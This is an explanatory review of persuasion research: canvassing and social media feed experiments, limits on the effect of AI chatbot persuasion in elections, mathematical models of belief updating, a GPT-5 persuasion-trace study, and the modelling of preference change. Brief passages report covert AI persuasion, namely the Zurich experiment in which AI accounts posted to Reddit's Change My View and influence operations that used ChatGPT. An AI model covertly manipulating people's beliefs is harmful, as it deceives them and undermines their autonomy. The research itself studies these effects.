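The two papers are compatible because the Miami study measured attitudes toward transgender people rather than votes for a candidate. In a general election, the party label already tells most voters which candidate they prefer, and both sides have spent months repeating their case, so one more visit adds little. Many of the Miami voters had probably given transgender people little thought, and no campaign was under way to argue the other side. The Miami canvassers also asked people to draw on their own experience, while most campaign contact delivers a message.

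The exceptions that Kalla and Broockman found fit this account. Contact changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In that situation, a visit can tell people something they didn't know and would object to. Contact also worked when it came long before election day and the researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect then decayed.

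Even when the average effect is zero, some groups of voters may respond. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran small experiments early in a campaign to see which voters it was persuading, then sent its canvassers to similar people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls, past experience and intuition. The persuadable groups remained persuadable until election day. This is encouraging for modelling individual responses, although the method relied on a new experiment in each race rather than a general rule about who is persuadable.

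### Experiments inside social media feeds

Unlike canvassers, social media companies can change what people see every day for months. Around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the algorithm that selects and ranks posts with a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility to the other party did not change detectably compared with the control group. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*,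 ran an experiment with 23,377 people that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

In another of the experiments, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid a random part of their sample to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Polarisation and turnout barely changed. Further analysis suggested that people who left Facebook knew less about the news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online.

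These results rule out large effects on the average participant over a few weeks or months of a heated campaign, when most people had already made up their minds. They don't measure the effects of years of use. Each experiment also changed some people's feeds while their friends' feeds stayed the same, so it could not capture any effect that depends on a whole community's feeds changing.

Another limit of experiments that turn a feed algorithm off is that they can miss lasting effects of earlier exposure to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, including opinions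 about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. If Facebook's algorithm had affected people in a similar way before 2020, the experiment that turned it off could have missed that effect.

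In a smaller study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them cooler by a similar amount.

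The browser extension let the researchers work without X's permission. In the Meta project, the academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group had not used Facebook's ordinary algorithm for the whole period.

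Observational research also depends on the companies for access to data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to track public posts, in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to data from the largest platforms, including non-public data since October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

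### Why large effects in studies are hard to see outside them

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion had affected elections and found almost none. One might expect some if a chatbot can shift someone's view by 10 points in nine minutes. His main case is the American midterm elections of November 2026. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

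This evidence is weaker than it looks. Without a control group, nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect of half a point. Any persuasion that happened before the last polls would also have shown up in those polls. More importantly, the large effects in the experiments came from conversations, whereas these were advertisements made with AI.

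Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that sent text messages to voters are more relevant. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied at all, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of a million voters, that is 17,000 who replied and between 1,700 and 3,400 who stayed, for much longer than participants in the experiments. If everyone who replied had moved by 3.9 points, as likely Trump voters did in the American experiment, the average shift across the million would have been

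0.017 × 3.9 ≈ 0.066 points.

With a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers, a researcher would need about 1.2 million people per group to detect a shift that small. The chatbot could have been as persuasive as in the experiment and still had no detectable effect on the result.

Lack of attention is therefore enough to explain the missing effects in this case. Simon prefers this explanation, and considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. The estimate he cites of the cost per persuaded voter includes the cost of reaching people. By that estimate, chatbots would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters as traditional methods for the same money, a useful but modest gain. Even this comparison assumes that traditional methods measurably persuade voters, which is doubtful in general elections given Kalla and Broockman's average effect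 of zero.

Attention also helps to explain the results of the covert University of Zurich experiment on Change My View. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) notes that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The people who posted had already asked for arguments and had to read the replies, so the AI didn't need to win their attention.

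Linch nevertheless rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, because its effects in the world look so limited. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes attracting attention and building relationships, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once a conversation has begun. A chatbot that nobody answers is therefore a poor persuader by Linch's definition, but may be an excellent one by the narrower definition.

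Competing messages could reduce the effects further. In most of the experiments, people heard one side and answered straight away, while voters hear from both sides for months. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots, each could win over thousands of people without changing the result. The effects of early campaign contact fade, which fits this explanation. The Miami study is evidence against a strong version of it, because the canvassers' effect survived the attack advertisement. However, a single advertisement is a mild test compared with a full campaign. If competition does reduce the effects, they should be larger in contests where only one side uses the technology, such as a local referendum with one well-funded campaign, and a field experiment could check this.

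Operators may also have used the technology poorly. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its starting point. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. A low score shows that few people saw the posts, but the scale doesn't measure whether the posts persuaded them. The report also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the 2024 tools it describes mostly produced short posts and comments. Operators who could hold long conversations with people might do better, though they would first have to find people willing to talk.

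None of these explanations covers people who already choose to talk to a chatbot every day. They give it the attention that campaigns struggle to get, usually with no one arguing the other side. If a popular chatbot moved its users' opinions by one point in the same direction, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because the conversations are private and regular users differ from other people in too many ways for a simple comparison. The company has the conversations but no record of what its users believed beforehand or afterwards. Tadepalli's essay excludes some forms of influence, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Its evidence from elections and social media posts also cannot settle the question for private chats.

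Researchers could test this by adapting the Facebook experiment that paid people to deactivate their accounts. They could pay a random half of a chatbot's regular users to stop using it for six weeks, then ask both halves about the same political issues. On the same assumptions about the spread of answers, detecting a difference of one point would take about 5,100 people per group. Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users. Researchers could run this experiment without the company's help, but a null result would be ambiguous for the same reason as on X, since opinions already absorbed from a chatbot might not fade within six weeks of stopping.

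## Mathematical models of how beliefs update

An experiment can show that a leaflet raises parents' belief in a vaccine's safety by 5 points on average. To predict from that average how much a second leaflet would add, or how far the first would move a parent whose belief starts at 10 per cent, researchers need a formula for how beliefs update.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 40 per cent means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the rule multiplies these by a number called the likelihood ratio:

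new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the message would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the hesitant parent thinks it 40 per cent likely that the vaccine is safe, and then reads that a trial found no serious side effects. If she considers such a report 1.83 times as likely for a safe vaccine as for an unsafe one, her odds rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 1.83 = 1.22, which is a belief of 55 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave her belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

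The same ratio changes people's beliefs by different amounts, depending on where they start. It raises the parent's belief by 15 percentage points, but it raises the belief of someone who starts at 10 per cent by only 7 points, to 17 per cent.

### A source who may be wrong

The parent may not know how far to trust whoever tells her about the trial. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports as if by tossing a coin. Let r be the chance that the source is reliable. If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)/2. If it is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, with probability (1 − r)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

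likelihood ratio = (1 + r) / (1 − r).

A source with a 29 per cent chance of being reliable therefore produces the ratio of 1.83.

The message also lowers the parent's estimate of the chance that the source is reliable, from 29 to 25 per cent, because she thought the claim more likely false than true. For a sceptic who initially gave the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, that estimate falls from 29 to 8 per cent. The source's next claim, on an unrelated matter, would have a likelihood ratio of 1.67 for the parent but only 1.17 for the sceptic.

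Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's version also allows for sources who are wrong more than half the time. If the parent thinks a salesman tells the truth 30 per cent of the time, his assurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and lowers her belief in his claim from 40 to 22 per cent.

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested both ideas. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a companion experiment, 131 people rated the speaker instead. Expected claims raised the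 speaker's perceived reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12.

The changes in perceived reliability support both models. Only Olsson and Angere's version predicts the fall of 0.72 points, but the fall has another possible explanation. People gave their first rating before they knew of any speaker, and may have assumed an ordinary, fairly trustworthy one. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict could then have removed that assumed support without persuading anyone that he tends to say the opposite of what is true.

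### Averaging other people's opinions

Another family of models leaves out probability theory. In the version that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of her own opinion and those of the people she listens to. If the parent gives her own view a weight of 0.75 and a doctor who is certain the vaccine is safe a weight of 0.25, her new belief is

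0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55.

Researchers can measure the weights directly. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) describes a study of how groups judge threatening objects. After the discussion, each participant received 100 chips, gave the others chips according to how much each had convinced them, and kept the rest. The shares of chips served as the weights.

With repeated averaging, the parent would eventually agree with the doctor completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model, from 1990, prevents this by tying people to their first opinion:

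new opinion = s × (average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × first opinion.

Suppose s is 0.5, and the parent weighs her own current view and the doctor's equally. Her belief rises from 40 to 55 after one conversation and to 59 after a second, but it never passes 60 however often they talk. If the conversations stop and she averages only with herself, she drifts back towards 40, losing half of the remaining change at each step. The follow-up results on policy positions did not fit this steady proportional loss, so this version is at best an incomplete explanation of why persuasion fades.

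Bounded confidence models limit who can influence whom. In a well-known one that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, people average only with those whose opinions lie within a set distance of their own. With a limit of 70 points, the doctor at 100 still influences a parent at 40 but not one at 10. Some values of the limit split a simulated population into camps that no longer influence each other. Adams and colleagues point out that an experimenter has no obvious way to set a real person's limit, which makes the model hard to test.

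### Why ordinary data cannot tell the models apart

All of these models can explain a change in belief from 40 to 55 per cent. The table shows what each model predicts next when its settings are chosen to fit that first change. All figures are beliefs in per cent.

| Model | After one message, from 40 | After a second, equal message | After one message, from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, separate sources | 55 | 69 | 17 |
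| Bayes' rule, same uncertain source twice | 55 | 64 | 17 |
| Averaging | 55 | 66 | 33 |
| Averaging tied to the first opinion | 55 | 59 | 33 |
| Bounded confidence, limit of 70 points | 55 | 66 | 10 |

The row for the same uncertain source assumes that an unreliable source would toss the coin again for its second message. If it would instead repeat its first message, the second message adds no information and belief stays at 55.

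The predictions of Bayes' rule and averaging differ by 3 points after the second message. In the earlier example of a scale with a reliability of 0.8, the noise in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so one person's answers could not show which model fits better. A large sample could, but only if the two messages were equally strong.

For people who start at 10 per cent, the predictions differ by 16 points. Detecting a gap that size takes about a thirtieth as many participants, so sceptics are the most informative people to study. Average effects, including those reported by Hackenburg and colleagues, contain little of this information because they pool people with different starting beliefs.

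Sceptics who answer 10 on the earlier scale actually believe 18 on average, because of regression to the mean. If they follow Bayes' rule, their belief rises from 18 to 29. A researcher who took their first answers at face value would see a rise from 10 to 29 and conclude that they were averaging, even though they all followed Bayes' rule. A control group of sceptics who receive no message would show that the true starting point is 18, and from there averaging predicts a rise to 38 or 39, not 29.

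Each model can also be defended against results that seem to contradict it. If sceptics move less than averaging predicts, a defender of averaging can say that they gave the doctor less weight. If they move a lot, a Bayesian can say that they took the message as unusually strong evidence. To rule out these explanations, the researcher has to fix or measure trust separately, as with the chips.

### An experiment that set the level of trust

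Adams and colleagues ran an online game in which they controlled the level of trust. The player had to find a hidden dot. A blue circle, which stood for the player's own opinion, had an 80 per cent chance of containing the dot. A red circle stood for somebody else's opinion, and a traffic light showed whether it had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of being informative. The player then drew a circle of her own. About 257 people played a total of 3,760 games.

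The game tested a model by André Martins in which people use Bayes' rule to judge an opinion and its source at the same time. The further an opinion is from their own, the more they suspect that the source has no useful information, and the less it influences them. The result is similar to bounded confidence, in which people ignore opinions beyond a set distance from their own, but without the sharp cutoff.

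When the circles overlapped, players shifted by about the predicted distance on average, but the predictions accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in their shifts. At the lowest level of trust, the predictions had no detectable relation to what players did. When the circles lay far apart, players should have ignored the red circle under the model, even if it was 80 per cent reliable, but they moved 44 per cent of the way towards it on average.

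That average looks like an averaging weight of 0.44, but the individual shifts clustered around distinct values. Adams and colleagues concluded that players were choosing between keeping the blue circle, adopting the red one and compromising. A model can therefore fit the average well but describe few of the individual players. People defending their own opinions might behave differently, since the players earned no money and had no attachment to the blue circle.

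### How people depart from Bayes' rule

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which the strength of the evidence is known, usually with coloured balls or chips drawn from a container. They often describe the answers with a more flexible formula, which the economist David Grether introduced:

new odds = (old odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^c.

Bayes' rule is the case where c and d are both 1. If c is below 1, people infer too little from the evidence, and if d is below 1, they give too little weight to what they already knew. Benjamin's review *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018, published as a handbook chapter in 2019) found that people generally make both errors.

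A single value of c turns out to be too simple. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, their estimates imply that people respond as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76.

Evidence that should take someone from 50 to 55 per cent under Bayes' rule takes them to about 56, and evidence that should take them from 50 to 90 takes them to only 83. People update correctly when the evidence should take them to about 64 per cent. The parent's ratio of 1.83 is almost exactly that strong, so Bayes' rule would be nearly right for a message of that strength.

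Small errors add up if people judge many weak claims one at a time. Ten independent claims with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise someone's belief from 50 to 72 per cent, but by this formula they would raise it to 81. That could help to explain why a chatbot's long lists of claims persuade people so well, but the explanation is speculative. Augenblick and colleagues also found errors in how people treat the number of signals, and their participants tended to undervalue several strong signals together. People listening to a chatbot must also judge for themselves how strong each claim is, and repeated claims are rarely independent.

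### Groups that move in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that people normally move in the direction of political information, even when it is unwelcome. Several theories hold instead that people reason against unwelcome information and can end up more convinced of their original view, which researchers call backlash or backfire. In Coppock's experiments, Democrats and Republicans, young and old, and people with more and less education all moved in the direction of the information by roughly the same amount. A typical effect was about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of it remained after ten days.

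Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read or not read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax of 14.5 per cent, then asked for their view of a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. They ran the experiment on about 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk and again on staffers, journalists, lawyers and others who work near policymaking. Among people who did not read the article, Democrats and Republicans differed by over a point in the first sample and about 2.5 points in the second. In both samples, the article moved each party by between half a point and a full point.

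Coppock separates a strong version of his claim from a weak one. The strong version is that information affects everyone equally. He says this is easy to disprove, because a big enough experiment will distinguish an effect of 3 points from one of 5. The weak version is that information doesn't move one group toward the position it supports and another group away from it. None of his experiments found such a case, and he describes backfire as "rare to nonexistent" in his finished book (2022).

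Whether groups with different starting beliefs move by similar amounts can help distinguish Bayes' rule from an averaging model. Suppose one group starts at 30 per cent and another at 70, and both receive a message with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, they rise to 39 and 78, gains of 9 and 8 points. An averaging model that also takes the first group to 39 takes the second only to 74, a gain of 4, because that group was already closer to the message's position. Bayes' rule therefore predicts nearly equal gains in the middle of the scale when everybody reads the message in the same way.

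The flat-tax experiment is too coarse to decide this. If Democratic policy professionals had averaged about 2.5 on the scale and Republican ones about 5, an averaging model would predict that Democrats moved a little over twice as far as Republicans. The gains were between half a point and a full point, so one group could have moved nearly twice as far as the other. An attitude on a seven-point scale also isn't a probability, so the formula for odds applies to it only by analogy. Even if the average changes were equal, individuals could have responded differently.

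The claim also applies only to information. Coppock suspects that any backlash that occurs comes from group cues, where people turn against a policy because of who supports it. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. Information*, report both backlash and parallel persuasion from experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model with uncertain sources can account for both, since an endorsement has a likelihood ratio below 1 when the listener thinks the endorser is more likely to endorse false claims than true ones.

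### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Belief polarisation happens when people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. Psychologists long treated it as a sign of irrationality. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that perfect Bayesians can also polarise if they differ in some other belief that affects what the evidence means.

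Imagine that a health agency announces that a vaccine is safe. Two parents agree about how likely such an announcement would be in each of four situations:

| | Vaccine is safe | Vaccine is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is honest | 90% | 10% |
| Agency hides problems | 20% | 80% |

The lower row describes an agency that runs reassurance campaigns mainly when it has something to hide. The parents disagree only about how likely the agency is to be honest and the vaccine to be safe.

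The trusting parent thinks the agency is 90 per cent likely to be honest. For her, the chance of the announcement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 if the vaccine is safe, and 0.17 by the same method if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4.9, so her belief that the vaccine is safe rises from 70 to 92 per cent. The suspicious parent thinks the agency is only 20 per cent likely to be honest. For him, the chance of the announcement is 0.34 if the vaccine is safe and 0.66 if it is not. His likelihood ratio is 0.52, so his belief falls from 30 to 18 per cent. The gap between them grows from 40 to 74 points, even though both updated their beliefs correctly.

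This could not have happened if the parents had agreed about the agency, because they would have had the same likelihood ratio. Jern and colleagues used networks of related beliefs to work out when two people should both strengthen their views, when both should weaken them, and when one should strengthen and the other weaken. They reinterpreted earlier studies of polarisation in this way, and their own experiment suggested that people tend to move in the predicted directions. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) fitted similar networks to experimental data on polarised beliefs about climate change.

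How often this happens outside the models is less clear. Earlier simulations in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) found it relatively common within the class of models considered, but they don't show how often real people hold the required beliefs. Coppock's experiments suggest that people seldom hold them about ordinary policy arguments. For example, both sides apparently agree that an argument for a flat tax counts in favour of a flat tax.

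Bayes' rule also cannot justify every kind of polarisation, as the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization*. Under the standard assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The suspicious father thinks there is a 56 per cent chance of the announcement, which would lower his belief to 18 per cent. Without it, his belief would rise to 45 per cent. The weighted average, 0.56 × 18 + 0.44 × 45, is about 30 per cent, which is his present belief, so he can't expect to become more suspicious on average. Yet people do predict which way their beliefs will shift, as a student might when leaving for a university where nearly everyone votes the same way. Dorst thinks these predictable shifts can also be rational, but he has to drop the standard assumptions to argue this.

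### Following a belief turn by turn

Most of these rules are consistent with two ratings per person. A belief trajectory can distinguish more of them, because they predict different shapes as well as different end points. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 90 per cent likely and hears four equally strong arguments against it. Her belief falls to 83, 73, 59 and then 44 per cent, in growing steps, if she follows Bayes' rule with the earlier ratio, whereas it falls to 68, 51, 38 and then 28 per cent, in shrinking steps, if she averages with a weight of 0.25.

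Moore and colleagues, who published their study in June 2026, recorded such trajectories with a system called PersuasionTrace. Participants in the United States rated a claim from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with OpenAI's GPT-5, and rated the claim again after every message from it and once more at the end. GPT-5 supported the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower and opposed it otherwise. Most conversations had four turns. The 255 participants, each of whom had one conversation, were spread over five groups:

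| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Conversation about an unrelated topic (control) | 9 |
| Standard claims | 32 |
| A decision from the participant's own life | 106 |
| Spoken conversation | 24 |
| One claim, with extra questions about related beliefs | 84 |

The standard, personal and spoken conversations all shifted people's answers significantly more than the control conversation did. Because GPT-5 always argued against the participant's first answer, some of the shift must be regression to the mean, and nine people are too few to measure how much.

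Moore and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the trajectories of the group of 84, who all discussed whether social media are making people stupid. One cluster of 44 people hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved about 44 points. They shifted a lot early on, drifted part of the way back and then settled.

The method divides any data into as many clusters as the researcher requests, in this case two, so the result does not show that people are either persuadable or unpersuadable. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved in total. People in the mobile cluster also tended to start with higher ratings, which left more room for a drop, and to receive more emotional messages. Because GPT-5 wrote its messages in reply to theirs, it might have used more emotion with people who were already wavering.

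Large early steps look more like averaging than like Bayes' rule with equal messages, but they would also appear if GPT-5 used its best argument first. The drift back is harder to explain, because none of the rules in the earlier table moves a person away from a persuader who keeps making equally good arguments. The later arguments may have been weaker, or participants may have remembered their own reasons while writing their replies. Selection could also contribute, because people whose early answers contained a large error by chance would be more likely to be put in the mobile cluster, and their later answers would then fall back.

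Moore and colleagues also scored GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. More appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in the group of 32 (p = 0.048) and in the 750 debates that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected (p = 0.031). Logic and emotion had no clear association with persuasion in either dataset. These styles were not assigned at random, so a stubborn listener may have prompted GPT-5 to cite more authorities.

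### A simulated listener with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues used this work to build a simulated participant that updates its beliefs by a variant of Bayes' rule. For each of 27 claims, one LLM proposed a few related beliefs and how they were connected, and another supplied the probabilities. For example, one related belief about social media was that short-video feeds reduce people's attention span.

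In each turn, an LLM first splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. It estimates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side (a score t from 0 to 1) and which related beliefs it concerns. For an argument that supports the persuader, the likelihood ratio is

1 + f × 2(t − 0.5),

where f combines the argument's relevance with how well its style suits the listener. Some simulated listeners respond to logic, others to emotion or authority. An argument that counts against the persuader's side divides the odds by a number of the same form instead. The program adjusts the whole network, and an LLM writes the listener's reply.

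For example, suppose the listener thinks it 40 per cent likely that feeds reduce attention spans. In the network, the claim that social media make people stupid is 80 per cent likely if feeds do this and 30 per cent likely if they don't, so its overall probability is 50 per cent. An argument with f = 0.5 and t = 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. It raises the belief about attention from 40 to 48 per cent, which in turn raises belief in the main claim from 50 to 54 per cent, even though the argument is only about attention.

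To test whether this listener behaves like a person, Moore and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-5.4, read conversations and the belief ratings and score them for human likeness from 0 to 100. The network scored 81.3 and real participants scored 80.0. An LLM told only to play the listener scored 64.7, and one whose instructions also described the network scored 64.2.

The two prompted LLMs changed their beliefs more when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave arguments, while the network did the opposite. In one case, repetition alone took an LLM listener's belief from 3 to 92 per cent. The choice of listener therefore changed how persuaders ranked. In a contest with five leading LLMs, the repeating program came second with one prompted listener, first with the other and last with the network. It seems safe to assume that people would resist repetition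 better than the prompted LLMs did, though no human participants faced it.

The human-likeness scores are weaker evidence because they measure similarity to GPT-5.4's picture of a person rather than to real people, which is how a simulation can score higher than real people do. The sample is also unclear, since the paper describes 50 conversations drawn from a human group that it lists as having 32.

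In a replay test, Moore and colleagues compared the simulated listeners with real people. They started each listener with the beliefs of a participant from the group of 84, then measured how far its final beliefs, and its changes in the related beliefs, were from those of people who had started with similar beliefs. As a reference, they made the same comparison between people, for the 76 who had at least one such match. Lower numbers mean a smaller error.

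| Listener | Human-likeness score | Replay error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 81.3 | 0.1429 |
| LLM with the network described to it | 64.2 | 0.1450 |
| LLM without it | 64.7 | 0.1454 |
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 |

The network again did better than the prompted LLMs, but by 0.0025 or less, a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call this a "pilot signal". All three simulations had smaller errors than real people did, but this isn't a sign of realism, because people vary and a program that always gave a typical answer would usually come closer to a given person than another individual would. The network's large advantage in the judge's scores nearly disappeared when the comparison was with people's own answers, which deserve more weight.

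The test covered only one claim and did not compare the network with any simple formula, so it does not show whether the network predicts people's beliefs better than plain averaging would. The data are public, and 28 of the 84 participants started within about 10 points of one end of the scale while GPT-5 argued for the other end. These are the informative cases, and fitting Bayes' rule and averaging to their trajectories would be an easy next step. However, 28 noisy records on one claim could distinguish only between rules that differ as widely as those two.

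## Why changing preferences are harder to model than changing beliefs

Facts about side effects can show whether the hesitant parent's belief about the HPV vaccine is accurate, but not whether she is right to prefer waiting a year. If she stops wanting to wait because a trial report has made her more confident that the vaccine is safe, a researcher can use Bayes' rule to judge whether the report justified her added confidence. But if she stops only because she now minds her daughter's discomfort less, the researcher can't judge that change the same way, because no fact shows how much a parent ought to mind it.

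Preferences can be inconsistent, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, or they can rest on a false belief. But two people can avoid both faults and still want opposite things.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains the difference by imagining someone who makes a decision for a group. If she has taken account of what the others know, they can't complain that she relies on her own beliefs, because they all want their beliefs to be true, but they can complain if she relies on her own preferences, which have no such shared aim. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of one person's earlier and later selves. A later belief usually draws on more evidence than an earlier one, which is a reason to trust it more, but a later preference has no such advantage.

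### Two explanations for one choice

Researchers often infer preferences from choices, but choices also depend on beliefs. Imagine a buyer who sees an advertisement claiming that a rival detergent does less harm to rivers than her usual one. Her usual brand is worth 6 to her, on some scale of value. The rival is worth

5 + p × v,

where p is how likely she thinks the claim is, and v is how much she cares about reducing the harm. The table shows two ways in which the advertisement could make her switch.

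| | p | v | Value of rival | Her choice | Value of rival if she were certain of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advertisement | 0.3 | 2 | 5.6 | Usual brand | 7 |
| After, if her belief changed | 0.6 | 2 | 6.2 | Rival | 7 |
| After, if her preference changed | 0.3 | 4 | 6.2 | Rival | 9 |

She switches by the same margin in both cases, so her purchase doesn't show which one happened. Correcting the claim wouldn't either. If she learned that the rival was no better for rivers, p would fall to zero, the rival would be worth 5 in both cases, and she would go back to her usual brand.

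Other questions would separate the two explanations. The researcher could ask her before and after the advertisement how likely she thinks the claim is. He could also ask how much extra she would pay if an independent laboratory guaranteed the claim, so that her answer depends only on how much she cares. Or he could offer her a river-friendly dish soap from another company. If the advertisement made her care more about rivers, she should also pay more for the soap, whereas a new belief about one detergent gives her no reason to. These answers are imperfect too, because someone who has just switched may report whatever belief justifies the purchase.

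Persuasion experiments have the same problem. In the Google DeepMind study, participants who changed their minds about which of two food supplements they preferred may have changed only their beliefs about what the supplements do.

### Explaining changed behaviour with stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining changes in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes, skills or information. They assumed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people.

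In Stigler and Becker's theory, people value goods for what they can produce with them, not for the goods themselves. For example, a listener uses her time and her musical knowledge to produce "music appreciation". The more good music she hears, the more she knows, and the more appreciation she gets from each hour. They call this accumulated knowledge "consumption capital". As the listener gets older, she consumes more appreciation because it takes her less time to produce, although her taste for it hasn't changed.

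They explain advertising in a similar way. Suppose a product costs c, and the buyer believes it gives her g units of what she ultimately wants. The price of one unit is then c/g. One of their examples is jewellery that people buy for social prestige. If an advertisement for a £100 necklace raises g from 1 to 1.25, the price of a unit of prestige falls from £100 to £80, whether or not the buyer's belief is correct. For the detergent, this theory predicts that the advertisement changed p but not v.

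A researcher can test that prediction, but not the general thesis. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that the thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. If p turned out not to have changed, an economist could look for some other knowledge or skill that had. Someone willing to add another hidden quantity can nearly always explain a change in behaviour with stable tastes, so whether a preference "really" changed is partly a matter of definition. It is more useful to know whether the change extends to other products, as in the dish soap test.

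Becker later tried another approach. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes a chapter in which he and Kevin Murphy treat advertisements as complements to the products they promote, meaning that having one makes the other more valuable.

### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that some experiences change what people value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she distinguishes two effects. An experience transforms someone epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. It transforms them personally if it changes things such as their core preferences and life goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, which does both.

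Observers can't easily tell a changed preference from a newly discovered one. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. People who taste it for the first time learn what it is like and how they value it. If someone expects to dislike durian and then asks for more, her preference may have changed, or she may have discovered a preference she already had. Asking her before and after the tasting doesn't show which happened, because she would give the same pair of answers in either case.

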